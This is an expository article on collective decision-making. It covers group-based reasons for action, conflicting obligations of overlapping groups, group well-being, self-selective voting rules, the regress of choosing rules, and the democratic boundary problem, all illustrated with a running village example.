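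### Reasons from several groups at once

Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, also thinks that people can have reasons to do their part in a group's action. Reasoning individually, Mina and Omar can conclude that they should match each other, but not that they should match on B. However, Woodard rejects the *willingness requirement*, the claim that such reasons exist only if enough of the others will cooperate.

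Woodard's main example is George, a character invented by Bernard Williams. George is a newly qualified chemist with a young family, and his only job offer is to develop chemical weapons. If he refuses, someone equally competent will take the job. Woodard thinks it would be rational for George to refuse, because refusing is his part in the best thing chemists could do together, which is for all of them to refuse. In Woodard's view, George has this reason even though the other chemists aren't willing to refuse.

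Woodard defends this by comparing a group's options to an individual's. A smoker deciding whether to quit shouldn't rule out quitting just because she predicts that she won't stick to it, since her options are the things she *could* do. The comparison isn't perfect, because her decision may change her own future behaviour, while George's decision won't change anyone else's. Woodard accepts this, but thinks that predictions affect only how strong a reason is, not whether it exists. Woodard (2017) likewise argues in *Three conceptions of group-based reasons* that what matters is what the members have the power to do, not whether they form an agent or would play their parts.

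The willingness requirement is attractive because it seems to prevent disasters, such as Mina pulling B alone. Woodard thinks we need it only if we accept *monism* about the unit of agency, the view that every practical problem has only one agent from whose standpoint we should reason. He prefers *pluralism*, the view that a person can have reasons as an individual and as a member of several groups, and that these reasons can conflict. In another of Williams's examples, a captain will shoot twenty captives unless Jim shoots one of them. On Woodard's view, Jim has a reason not to shoot, because the best thing he and the captain could do together is to shoot nobody. But Jim's individual reason to save nineteen lives is much stronger.

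### Ann, Bob and Cat

The disagreement matters most when groups overlap. Suppose Ann and Bob can spend Saturday mending Ann's fence, or Bob and Cat can spend it clearing Cat's ditch. Each job is worth 6. All three can instead repair a footbridge, which is harder and worth 10 but fails if anyone stays away. Anything else is worth nothing. Assume for now that these numbers measure the total good done, regardless of who benefits, and that Ann will go wherever Bob goes.

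| Who is deciding | If Cat will join in | If Cat will stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | Bridge, 10 | Fence, 6 |
| Bob and Cat | Bridge, 10 | Bridge, 10 |
| All three | Bridge, 10 | Bridge, 10 |
| Bob alone | Bridge, 10 | Fence, 6 |

Ann and Bob must take Cat's refusal as given because they can't change it. But a group that includes Cat could do better if she came, so her refusal is part of what that group does wrong. Even if Cat stays at home, the three together ought to repair the bridge, while Ann and Bob as a pair ought to mend the fence, and Bob can't do his part in both.

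There is no conflict if Cat joins in. If three people together do the best they can, no two of them could do better while the third carried on as before, because then the three together could also have done better. Donald Regan made a general claim of this kind in 1980. So when all groups aim at the same total good, what they ought to do can conflict in this way only if somebody fails to do their part in the best plan.

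If Ann and Bob don't know what Cat will do, they can compare a guaranteed 6 with a chance at 10. They should go to the bridge if they think she is more than 60 percent likely to come.

### Should one group have priority?

One proposal is that Bob should always follow the largest group. But if Cat stays at home, Bob and Ann waste the day at a bridge they can't repair. It is also unclear how large a group to consider, since the three neighbours belong to a village, a country and humanity. What the largest group ought to do is what would be best if everyone did their part, but in Bob's situation some people often don't.

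Regan's answer was that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best results possible given what those who aren't cooperating do. Bob should therefore work on the bridge if Cat is willing and on the fence if she isn't. The rule doesn't always pick out one group. If Ann will work only on the fence and Cat only on the ditch, Bob has two willing partners and two options worth 6. This isn't a problem, because he can choose either.

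Pluralists give no group priority over any other. If Cat stays at home, Bob has a strong reason to mend the fence and a weaker one to go to the bridge, as his part in what the three could have done. If the weaker reason is worth a fixed share of the bridge's value, that share must be below 0.6, or Bob ought to go to the bridge even though he would achieve nothing there. Even a tiny share can give this result when the stakes are higher. If the bridge were worth 10,000 and the share were a thousandth, Bob would have a reason worth 10 to go to the bridge and one worth only 6 to mend the fence.

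Dietz uses the lever case to make this objection to Woodard. Suppose Mina's reason to do her part in an unrealised plan is a thousandth as strong as the pair's reason to save a million people. Her reason then has a strength of 1,000 and outweighs her reason to save a hundred people by matching Omar on A. A cap on such reasons would prevent this, but any particular cap seems arbitrary. Dietz acknowledges that Woodard never proposed a fixed share. But without some account of how strong these reasons are, pluralism doesn't settle where Bob should go.

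Regan's rule therefore gives Bob the best guidance of the three. The claim about what all three neighbours ought to do can still be true as a criticism of what they do together. George's case is the best argument for something more, but people who feel he should refuse may simply think that making chemical weapons is wrong whoever else does it.

### What the logic of obligation settles

The table relied on a prediction about Cat. Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation, offers a way to avoid such predictions. In *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) extend a theory by the philosopher John Horty that compares actions by *dominance*. One group action dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever outsiders do, and better in at least one case. A group ought to bring about whatever every one of its undominated actions guarantees.

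With the original numbers, this requires only that Ann and Bob stay together. The fence guarantees 6, while the bridge yields 10 or nothing depending on Cat, so neither dominates the other. No other plan does better than the fence.

Tamminga and Hindriks sort outcomes only into ideal and not ideal, so to apply their results we have to decide which values count as ideal. If only 10 is ideal, everyone ought to go to the bridge, even if Cat is certain to stay at home. If 6 or more is ideal, Ann and Bob can guarantee an ideal result with the fence but not with the bridge, so they ought to mend the fence. For the same reason, Bob and Cat ought to clear the ditch. The two pairs then have contradictory obligations about where Bob should be.

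Their theorems show when this can happen:

- Two groups with no members in common never have contradictory obligations. They could both do what they ought at the same time, and the same statement would then have to be both true and false.
- Two groups that share a member can have contradictory obligations, because the shared member can't do two things at once.
- A group and its own subgroup never have contradictory obligations. The group can swap the subgroup's part in its plan for one of the subgroup's undominated actions, and the plan will be at least as good.
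- If two overlapping subgroups have contradictory obligations about something, a larger group that contains both has no obligation about it either way.

The third result doesn't contradict the table, where what Ann and Bob ought to do conflicted with what all three ought to do, because those oughts depended on a prediction. The fourth result counts against giving priority to the largest group, because in this framework, when two pairs disagree about where Bob should be, all three together have no obligation that could decide between them.

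A group's obligation also doesn't determine which action each member should take. Suppose Mina and Omar could save everyone by both pulling A or by both pulling B. "Both pull A or both pull B" is a bad plan because it allows each of them to pull either one, so Mina could pull A while Omar pulls B. Tamminga and Hindriks show that a plan is safe if it is *closed*, meaning that every combination of the individual actions it allows is also in the plan. "Both pull A" is closed because it allows each of them only one action.

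Jackson's principle faces a challenge when the plan is for two people to pull lever A but both absent-mindedly pull lever B. The pair does what it ought, though neither person does what the plan required. Jackson could reply that each person still pulled the right lever, given what the other did. Jackson and his critics may therefore mean different things by a member's act being right.

### Do groups have interests of their own?

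So far, every group has aimed at the same total good. If each group aims instead at its own members' good, what the groups ought to do can conflict even when everyone is willing. Suppose the fence is worth a total of 6 to Ann and Bob and nothing to Cat, the ditch is worth a total of 6 to Bob and Cat and nothing to Ann, and the bridge is worth 5 to Ann, 5 to Cat and nothing to Bob. Ann and Bob ought to choose the fence, and Bob and Cat the ditch, because each pair would gain only 5 from the bridge. But all three together ought to choose the bridge, which is worth 10 to them. If Ann and Cat could each pass one point of their benefit to Bob, neither pair would lose by choosing the bridge.

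*Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (2008), by Barteld Kooi and Allard Tamminga, studies such conflicts using a logic in which a moral code can reflect the interests of a particular group. Conflicts are possible with two groups or two codes, but never for one group judged by one code.

In this example, a group's interest is just the total of its members' benefits. That fits *normative individualism*, the view that only individual people ultimately matter and matter equally. Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, accepts this view but argues that we may still evaluate what happens to a group as such. For example, when women in some countries changed what people expected of them at home and at work, they also changed the choices open to people not yet born. Nobody could have listed those people or calculated the effect on each of them, but it made sense to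 say that the position of women had improved.

Suppose the village has always excluded its tenants from decisions about land. A survey might show that few of the present tenants mind, but the exclusion will also affect future tenants. On Lyon's view, the village can treat tenants' standing as something to improve, even though that standing matters only because it affects individuals. An individualist can accept this, so it gives the village no reason to add "the tenants" to the table as an eighteenth member with interests of their own.

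Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, takes more seriously the idea that a group itself can do well or badly, and distinguishes four positions:

- **Eliminative:** groups exist but have no well-being. This seems plausible for a queue outside a shop.
- **Reductive:** a group's well-being depends only on how well its members are doing.
- **Partial:** it depends partly on the members' well-being and partly on something else, such as success in the group's mission.
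- **Independent:** it doesn't depend on the members' well-being at all. A company's well-being might consist in its profits.

The right answer may differ between kinds of group. Simple versions of the reductive view also have awkward results. If we add up well-being, a large enough crowd of people whose lives are barely good counts as better off than a billion people with excellent lives. If we take the average, 99 unhappy people and one extraordinarily fortunate person could count as better off than 100 people who are all moderately well off.

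Wiland also asks whether a group's success can be good for a member in itself, and not just because she wanted it or enjoys it. Suppose two runners each finish sixth in their own team, with the same time. Only the first five count towards a team's result, so neither affects who wins. Both want the first runner's team to win and are equally pleased when it does. Wiland finds it plausible that the first runner still benefits in a way the second doesn't. A sceptic could say that belonging to a winning team is the runner's own achievement, which would explain the benefit without mentioning the team's well-being.

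These views affect what belongs in the village's table. Suppose the village's choir would gain a rehearsal room if the village built the clinic. If the choir's well-being is just that of its singers, their scores already include it, and a separate row for the choir would count it twice. If singers also benefit directly when their choir does well, that benefit belongs in their own scores too. A separate row would add something only on the partial and independent views, and the village would then need a reason to accept less well-being for some villager for the sake of a success that might make no one's life better.

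## Choosing the rule for choosing

Counting first places suits the seven villagers who want the playground (A), the Borda count suits the six who want the clinic (B), and summing strengths suits the four who want the flood wall (C). To choose among these rules, the villagers need a second rule, and if they disagree about that one too, they need a third. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962, writing that anyone who proposes a rule for making constitutional choices still has to answer the question "How is the rule itself chosen?" (quoted in Barbera and Jackson, *Choosing How to Choose*, 2000).

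How much the regress matters depends on why we want a rule. *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process* (1972) separates three purposes: to justify a decision, to advise someone which rule to support, and to predict which rules people will agree on. A villager who wants advice can back the rule she thinks fair, or the one that gets her what she wants. A forecaster only needs to know which rules would last. The regress is most serious for someone trying to justify a decision. If he tells the eleven villagers who preferred the playground that they should accept the clinic because the Borda count selected it, they can ask why the village should use the Borda count.

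### Voting on the rules

Suppose each villager judges a rule only by the land use it would select. Each villager's ranking of the three uses then determines their ranking of the three rules.

| Villagers | Ranking of uses | Ranking of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A over B over C | First places, Borda count, summed strengths |
| 6 | B over C over A | Borda count, summed strengths, first places |
| 4 | C over A over B | Summed strengths, first places, Borda count |

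If the villagers use the Borda count to choose between keeping it and switching to a count of first places, they are taking a majority vote, because the Borda count is the same as majority voting when there are two candidates. The Borda count would select the clinic and first places would select the playground. The seven and the four prefer the playground, so the Borda count loses 11 to 6. If the villagers then use first places to choose between keeping it and switching to summed strengths, it loses 10 to 7, because summed strengths would select the wall, which the six and the four prefer to the playground.

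Summed strengths is a *self-selecting rule*. A villager who scores the wall at 9 has the same reason to score at 9 any rule that leads to the wall, so each rule gets the total of the option it yields. The option with the highest total in the full list also has the highest total in any shorter list that includes it, so no rival can do better. (Thirteen villagers would rather have the Borda count and its clinic, but this rule doesn't count heads.)

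All this assumes that strengths of preference can be compared between villagers. With enough extra weight for the seven, the playground would have the highest total, and a sum with those weights would also select itself. Two villagers who disagree about the weights can therefore each defend a self-selecting rule. If the village stops comparing strengths and rescales everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, the sum no longer selects itself. It picks the wall from the full list, but with only the wall and the clinic left, everyone gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. The choice is then a majority vote again, which the rescaled sum loses to the Borda count by 13 to 4.

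If the villagers put all three rules on the list at once, their rankings of the rules exactly match their rankings of the uses, so each rule selects itself. The same happens when they vote on how to choose the rule, and at every level after that. Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (2006) gives a similar example with 19 voters, in which four rules pick four different options and each rule selects itself over the other three. Selecting itself from one list of rivals is therefore a weak test of a rule.

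### Koray's theorem

The economist Semih Koray used a much more demanding test in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems* (2000). A rule is *universally self-selective* if it selects itself under every profile and against every finite list of rivals. People are indifferent between rules that lead to the same option, and a rule passes if it selects itself under at least one way of breaking those ties.

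Koray considered rules that use only rankings, always name one winner and work for any number of options. He also required them to be *neutral*, meaning they don't favour an option because of its name, and *unanimous*, meaning an option wins if it is everybody's favourite. He proved that the only such rules that are universally self-selective are dictatorships. A dictatorship is self-selective because the dictator, say the oldest villager, will choose a rule that gives him his favourite option, and his own rule always does.

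To see why other rules fail, suppose one rule picks the clinic from the full list and a rival, such as counting first places, picks the playground. The villagers rank these two rules as they rank the clinic and the playground. If the first rule is neutral and selects itself, it must also pick the clinic when the clinic and the playground are the only options. The same argument works for any shorter list that includes the clinic, because for each option on the list we can find a rule that picks it. So a self-selecting rule must keep its winner when losing options drop out. The Borda count violates this condition, which is called contraction consistency.

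The rest of the proof reduces the problem to Arrow's. Suppose the rule picks X over Y and Y over Z. When all three are available, it can't pick Y, because it would then have to pick Y over X, and it can't pick Z, because it would then have to pick Z over Y. So it picks X, and must therefore also pick X over Z. Its choices between pairs thus form a consistent ranking, and each choice depends only on how people rank that pair, as Arrow's Independence condition requires. The usual argument about decisive subgroups then shows that somebody is a dictator.

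Koray states that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it satisfies the Pareto condition and Independence. For rules based on rankings, the self-selection test therefore faces the same obstacle as Arrow's conditions.

### Fewer rivals, or fewer profiles

Koray's test pits a rule against every other rule, including rules no group would consider, such as always choosing the oldest villager's least favourite option. Koray and Slinko therefore imagine a constitution that excludes *inefficient* rules, which sometimes pick an option when everybody prefers another.

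With at least three people, this allows only one new kind of self-selecting rule, a *Pareto antidictatorship*. It removes any option that everybody ranks below the same alternative, then picks whichever remaining option one named person likes least. In the village, it would build the wall if that person belonged to the seven, the playground if they belonged to the six, and the clinic if they belonged to the four. Koray and Slinko argue that the rule takes account of everyone's opinion and gives nobody an unfair advantage. But the named villager could get her favourite by reversing her ranking, and it is hard to see why the other sixteen would agree to the rule. Even with silly rivals excluded, the Borda count is not self-selecting, because in the village it loses to plurality rule.

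Koray's result still holds when a rule is compared with only one rival at a time, as happens in most referendums on voting systems. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) proves that a neutral rule that selects itself against each rival alone also selects itself against every list of rivals. The paper gives three examples of such referendums. In 1918, 66.8 percent of Swiss voters chose proportional representation over the existing majority system. In 1993, 53.6 percent of New Zealand's voters chose to replace first-past-the-post, and in 2011, 67.9 percent of Britain's voters chose to keep it.

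Limiting the profiles helps more. Suppose we consider only profiles with a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* shows that the rule that picks this winner is then the only one that is self-selecting, neutral and unanimous and treats all voters alike. If another rule picked a different option, a majority would prefer the Condorcet winner and so would vote to change the rule.

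The village has no Condorcet winner. Whatever option a rule picks there, a majority prefers the option that one of the other familiar rules would pick. Any rule that follows the majority between two options will therefore choose some rival rule over itself. The problem would disappear if discussion persuaded the four to rank the clinic second.

### Thresholds that nobody can vote out

Unlike the villagers, people who write a constitution often don't know what each rule would do for them, because they can't foresee the decisions that others will make under it. Barbera and Jackson study a group that will later vote on whether to make a change. A rule is a threshold *s*, and the change passes if at least *s* people vote for it. Each person knows only the probability that they will favour the change, and cares equally about getting a change they want and stopping one they don't want. A threshold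 of *s* is *self-stable* if there is no other threshold that at least *s* people would prefer. An existing rule therefore only has to avoid being voted out, whereas in Koray's test it has to win a contest.

If everyone is equally likely to favour change and the group has an odd number of members, majority rule is the only self-stable threshold. This holds even for a cautious group in which each person has only a 1 percent chance of favouring change. Suppose ten of seventeen people end up favouring a change. Anyone considering that case in advance is more likely to be one of the ten than one of the seven, so everyone would want the ten to win.

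When people differ, there may be no self-stable threshold. Barbera and Jackson describe five people, three with a 1/2 chance of favouring change, one with a 3/8 chance and one with a 3/16 chance. The first three want a threshold of 2, the fourth wants 3 and the fifth wants 4. If the threshold is 3, the first three have enough votes to lower it to 2. But once it is 2, the other two have enough votes to raise it again. Thresholds of 1, 4 and 5 aren't self-stable either.

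Many groups keep their rules stable by making them harder to change than ordinary decisions are to make. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule is always self-stable if amending it requires unanimity, because any other threshold would leave at least one person no better off. A rule is less stable when changing it takes a smaller majority than the decisions it governs. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. That year, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4 percent of the vote and lowered the requirement to 55 percent.

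A self-stable rule isn't necessarily good, and Barbera and Jackson say they aren't trying to show which constitutions are better. In another of their examples, four people who nearly always oppose change want a threshold of 8 out of 10, and six who nearly always favour it want a threshold of 4. If amendments require unanimity, every threshold from 4 to 8 would last once adopted, because moving it would always make one side worse off.

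Someone also has to choose the amendment rule. Barbera and Jackson mention the possibility of a further rule for amending that one, and so on. Their model in effect uses the same amendment rule at every higher level, which ends the regress by assumption.

### When higher levels stop mattering

*Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (2017) describes another solution, proposed by Suzuki and Horita, which is to ask whether the regress would eventually stop making a difference. The group uses one fixed menu of rules to choose a rule, to choose a rule for choosing a rule, and so on. A profile *converges* to an option if, at some level, every rule on the menu leads to that option. The group can then stop, because it no longer matters which rule it uses.

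Suppose the village's menu contains first places, the Borda count and a rule that picks the option with the fewest last places. Six villagers rank the playground last, four the clinic and seven the wall, so the third rule picks the clinic, as the Borda count does. The villagers now use the same three rules to choose among them:

- Eleven people prefer the playground to the clinic, so eleven rank first places at the top. A count of first places selects it, which leads to the playground.
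- The Borda count also selects it, unless nearly everyone prefers the same one of the two clinic rules to the other.
- The third rule still leads to the clinic. Six people rank first places last, and the other eleven last places fall on the two clinic rules, so one of those has at most five.

Two of the three second-level rules now lead to the playground. At the third level, the eleven rank those two above the rule that leads to the clinic. If the eleven all put the same playground rule first, and the six put the other playground rule last, all three methods select the same rule, and the village has converged on the playground. Since the playground and the clinic were the only options, this result is the majority's choice between them.

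In a very large electorate with three options, if every ranking is equally likely, at least two of the three rules on this menu disagree about 46.5 percent of the time, yet 98.2 percent of profiles converge. In the remaining 1.8 percent, the three rules pick three different options and the higher levels change nothing. A profile counts as converging if there is at least one way for people to rank the rules they are indifferent between that leads to agreement, so these figures don't show that an actual group would reach agreement.

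The result also depends on which rules are on the menu, so a villager who could choose them would have little need to argue about which is best. With first places, summed strengths and the worst-off rule, the village can converge to the wall, because the last two rules already pick it and ten villagers prefer it to the playground. The Borda count, the fewest last places and Moulin's veto core all pick the clinic straight away. With first places, the Borda count and summed strengths, the village never converges.

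### Consent, inheritance and fixed points

According to Barbera and Jackson, Buchanan and Tullock avoided the regress by concentrating on full consent. If all seventeen villagers accept the Borda count, none of them will ask why the village should use it. But once the villagers can see which use of the land each rule would select, they are no more likely to agree on a rule than on a use. Agreement is easier to reach in advance. For instance, people who are all equally likely to favour change would all choose majority rule. Requiring consent also means setting a default for when consent fails, and anyone who likes the default can withhold consent to get it.

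A second response is to accept a starting point that nobody chose. Most groups inherit a rule and use it until they change it. If the village inherited the Borda count, it could vote to replace it with a count of first places, and then vote to replace that with summed strengths, which would then keep selecting itself. This would explain how the village came to build a wall, but it wouldn't justify the wall to the seven unless there was also some reason to accept the inherited rule or the steps that followed.

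Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face a similar regress. A person who is unsure which moral theory is true may look for a principle that says how to act when unsure, and may then be unsure of that principle too. Some philosophers conclude that at least one principle must apply to people whatever they believe. In the village, that principle might be that everyone's view counts equally. The villagers would not need to vote for it, and someone who disputed it would be asking for a moral argument, which another vote couldn't supply.

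Others hope for a *fixed point*, a value that further reflection leaves unchanged. Suppose Ruth gives equal credence to two moral theories, one of which puts the value of the wall at 0 and the other at 1 on the same scale. She is also equally unsure about two methods for handling this uncertainty. The first takes the average, 0.5. The second is more cautious and goes halfway from the average to the lowest estimate, which gives 0.25. She can then apply both methods to 0.5 and 0.25, which gives 0.375 and about 0.313. The next round gives about 0.344 and 0.328. Each round cuts the gap to a quarter of its size, and both values approach one-third, so Ruth can settle on that value without deciding which method is right.

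This works for any finite set of methods if Ruth's credences in them are the same at every level, small changes in the estimates make only small changes in the results, and each method gives a value strictly between the lowest and highest estimates. The last condition is easy to break. If Ruth gives 99 percent credence to the average and 1 percent to taking the lowest estimate, the value eventually falls to zero. If she also gives some credence to taking the highest estimate, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates never closes.

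The villagers' voting rules leave just as little room for compromise, because each rule selects one use for the plot and no option lies halfway between a playground and a clinic. A fixed point might help them more in deciding how high to build a wall, if they could agree on how much weight to give each method.

### Caring about the rule itself

The regress continues so easily partly because of the assumption that people care only about results, which automatically gives each villager a preference about rules, about rules for choosing rules, and so on without end. A real villager might think that the village should vote by majority and have no opinion about the third level.

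The assumption can also produce strange results. Koray and Slinko describe three people choosing among five options. Two rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and the third ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. The Borda count picks *b*, by 9 points to 8 for *a*. If the group then uses the Borda count to choose between itself and a dictatorship of the first person, the dictatorship wins by two votes to one, because the dictator would pick *a*, which two of the three prefer to *b*. Someone who objects to dictatorship would probably not want to live under one just because it gave a good result once. Koray and Slinko credit this objection to Houy, who studied people who value rules for their own sake, and accept that it is important.

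In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) set out a way to record such concerns. They treat a decision as a profile, a rule and an outcome, and sort people's demands by which of these they refer to. A quorum is a demand on the profile. "The rule must be Pareto-efficient" is a demand on the rule, while "The outcome must be Pareto-optimal" is a demand on the outcome, which a bad rule can meet by luck. Some demands concern both the rule and the outcome. For example, a researcher might want plurality voting for a best-paper prize but not mind another rule if her own paper won. Abramowitz and Mattei don't say which demands are reasonable, so their framework helps the villagers describe a disagreement about rules but doesn't settle it.

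The villagers could instead vote on which properties a rule should have. In *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria*, Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri (2025) work through a proposal of this kind by Nurmi. Three people rank six properties, and the Borda count combines their rankings into one that puts monotonicity first. The group keeps the rules that have the top property, then those that also have the second, and so on, stopping before no rules are left. Only the Kemeny rule and Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win, remain of the seven candidate rules. In the village, the Kemeny rule picks the playground and Copeland's method ends in a three-way tie. The Borda count, which the group used to rank the properties, is not one of the two remaining rules.

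Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, avoids choosing a single rule. Each person names the procedure they think is right, and the group takes the option picked by the most people's procedures. Suppose eight villagers support the Borda count, five support counting first places and four support the Kemeny rule. The last two rules both pick the playground, so it wins by nine to eight, although the Borda count has the most supporters. This respects people's views about procedure without requiring them to agree. But this method is itself a procedure, and the eight could ask why the village should count supporters of options rather than supporters of rules.

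### Does self-selection justify a rule?

Koray and Slinko call a rule that fails to select itself inconsistent, because it rejects itself by its own rationale. That would be a serious objection to a rule whose whole purpose was to give people what they prefer on each occasion, but people defend rules for other reasons. Someone may support the Borda count because it treats voters equally or works well over many decisions, and neither reason implies that it must win a vote about this plot.

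Passing the test proves even less. A dictatorship passes, and so does a sum of strengths with any fixed set of weights. A rule that always picks the option using the most concrete also passes, because no other rule can rank above it when rules are compared by how much concrete their choices use. These rules are consistent, but that gives a villager who objects to dictatorship, or to using so much concrete, no reason to accept them.

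If the villagers want the rule most likely to identify the best use of the land, they need evidence about how reliable each rule is. The 11 to 6 vote against the Borda count isn't such evidence, because the eleven chose to count first places solely to get the playground. The villagers could instead vote on which rule is most reliable, but this would treat their votes as judgments about a question with a correct answer, and the village would need some reason to think that villagers are good at judging voting rules.

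## Who counts as a member, and values about other people's values

The seventeen villagers own the plot, but suppose ten tenants also live in the village, all near the river. Each tenant ranks the flood wall (C) first, the clinic (B) second and the playground (A) third. If only the owners vote, the clinic wins the Borda count. If the tenants vote too, the wall wins with 34 points, against 29 for the clinic and 18 for the playground.

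If the owners decide by majority whether to let the tenants vote, and care only about the result, they exclude the tenants by 13 to 4, because thirteen owners prefer the clinic to the wall. If the owners and tenants decide together, they include the tenants by 14 to 13. Each electorate votes to keep its current membership, and neither vote shows which electorate is right.

The political theorist Frederick Whelan called the question of who belongs to the group the *boundary problem* in 1983. If the people affected by a decision should make it, somebody must first decide who is affected. If that decision should also be democratic, the people it affects should make it, and somebody must first decide who they are. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, quotes Whelan's conclusion that this is "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible". Whelan thought democracy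 presupposes a group and can't provide a way to form one.

In an earlier draft, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004), Arrhenius suggested that the regress ends once everybody is included. He later withdrew this suggestion because nothing guarantees that the group grows at each step. The owners could vote on whether to include the tenants, then on who may vote on that question, and so on, and split 13 to 4 every time.

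Arrhenius has a better reply, that we don't need a vote to find out who is affected. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, but none of them thinks we should choose a definition of well-being by asking which one would produce the most of it. Similarly, a theory of democracy can specify who ought to have a say, and we can judge the theory by argument and evidence. This answers Whelan's claim that the idea is incoherent. It helps less when owners and tenants disagree about which houses a flood would reach, because they still have to agree on who will settle the question.

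Some philosophers conclude that we should keep existing boundaries, because any change would replace one arbitrary line with another. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, answers that new boundaries have sometimes allowed people who couldn't govern themselves together to form working democracies. Others would leave every boundary permanently open to challenge. Miller worries that this would make groups too unstable for their decisions to fit together over time.

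### Everyone who is affected

Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. The Danes had almost no say, though Arrhenius points out that they would arguably have suffered most from a serious accident. Cases like this support the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects.

Who is affected can depend on what the group decides. Suppose the wall would push flood water onto a hamlet downstream, while the clinic would not affect the hamlet. The village should then consult the hamlet only if it is going to choose the wall, so it would have to know the result of the vote before it could say who should take part.

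The political philosopher Robert Goodin therefore proposed including everyone who *might* be affected. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he restates the principle to cover anyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. That is nearly everyone, since even a village could spend its money on aid to people on another continent. Goodin accepts that this means a single worldwide electorate voting on everything, although he grants that it may be politically impossible and even undesirable in the world as it is.

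Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that people adopted the all-affected principle to help them draw boundaries, but Goodin's version draws none. It doesn't provide a second-best boundary either. If the whole world can't vote on a village's plot, that doesn't mean the country should vote instead of the village, because the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one.

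Goodin replies that including too many people does no harm, because if people vote only on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. But random votes rarely cancel exactly. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand affected people and a million unaffected ones. If the million vote by tossing coins, their votes will typically split by a margin of about a thousand, so the affected people would lose about one time in six even if unanimous. If they split 600 to 400, their majority would lose about 42 percent of the time. Goodin's argument works if the million stay at home, but Lagerspetz doubts that they would. Real voters often act on trivial interests, on prejudice, or on a wish to run other people's lives.

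Arrhenius avoids the circle without including everyone. He counts a person as affected if the available options differ in value for that person, which we can know before anybody votes. Suppose one policy gives group X 10 and group Y −10, and another gives X 5 and Y 0. Y has 10 points at stake, so it is affected whichever policy wins. Similarly, the hamlet would have a say whenever the wall is one of the options.

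The village still has to draw up the list of options. If the owners list only the playground and the clinic, the hamlet has nothing at stake, so it has no say and cannot propose dredging the river, which would protect both the village and the hamlet. Goodin's phrase about any possible agenda would include the hamlet, but it would also include almost everybody else. Arrhenius counts control over the agenda as a form of influence, so he could give the hamlet a right to make proposals without giving it a vote on every use of the plot.

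Some people can also have more influence over a decision than others. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer affects all five, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. Arrhenius replies that she has so much more at stake that she should have a veto, while the men may at most try to persuade her. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) finds this kind of answer unconvincing as a general theory. Job applicants are deeply affected by who gets the job but shouldn't sit on the hiring committee, and several committees could be acceptable. On this view, no single principle determines who should decide, because the answer depends on what the practice is for and what would work.

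If everyone's voting weight matched their stake, who counts as a member would matter much less, because people with no stake would have no weight even if the village invited them. Between the clinic and the wall, the four owners who want the wall would outweigh the other thirteen by 40 to 13. But this is the sum of strengths in another form, so the village would need to know how much everyone has at stake, including people outside it.

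Another regress seems possible. Your vote may affect me, so perhaps I should have a vote on how you vote, and someone else a vote on that. Arrhenius answers that the later votes would only repeat the original decision, because they have the same possible results and the same people have the same amounts at stake.

The main alternative is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a vote to those who must obey the decision. Olympe de Gouges used this idea during the French Revolution to argue that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to sit in the legislature. The principle would include tenants who have to follow the village's rules and exclude the hamlet. Miller thinks it is usually the better principle, because laws that shape a person's whole life threaten their independence in a way that most other effects don't. But we can apply it only after we know which body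 makes rules for which area, and that may be what people disagree about.

### Groups that define their own members

A society sometimes has to decide which of its members belong to a smaller group. For example, a state that lets Sikhs look after certain temples may need to know who is a Sikh. Kasher and Rubinstein, in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, treat this as an aggregation problem. Each person lists everyone they consider a member of the group, possibly including themselves, and a rule combines these lists into one official list.

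Suppose fishing rights on the river belong to the fishers, and three people disagree about who the fishers are.

| | Is Ines a fisher? | Is Tom a fisher? | Is Ruth a fisher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ruth | Yes | No | No |

If membership requires everyone's agreement, only Ines is a fisher. If each person decides their own membership, Ines and Tom are both fishers. Asa Kasher had earlier proposed a third method, which starts with the people whom everyone accepts and keeps adding anyone whom at least one existing member accepts. Here it starts with Ines. She accepts Tom and Ruth, so all three are fishers, even though Ruth denies being one.

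Kasher and Rubinstein propose five conditions:

- **Consensus:** a person whom everyone names is a member, and a person whom nobody names is not.
- **Symmetry:** if two people's positions in the lists are mirror images, both are members or neither is.
- **Monotonicity:** a member doesn't lose membership because one more person names them, and a non-member doesn't gain it because one person stops.
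- **Independence:** whether a person is a member depends only on who names that person and on which other people are members.
- **The liberal principle:** if anybody considers themselves a member, the group isn't empty. If anybody considers themselves a non-member, the group doesn't include everyone.

Only one rule meets all five conditions, and it makes you a member if and only if you say you are. Suppose Ines calls herself a fisher and the rule leaves her out. By monotonicity, she stays out if everyone else stops naming her. Now suppose that Ines and everyone the rule accepts after that change name only themselves, and everybody else names no one. By consensus, nobody else gets in. By symmetry, those who named themselves are all in or all out, and the liberal principle rules out an empty group, so they are all in. But the other members are the same as before, and Ines is still the only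 person who names her, so by independence she should still be out, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that the rule can't admit anyone who denies being a member.

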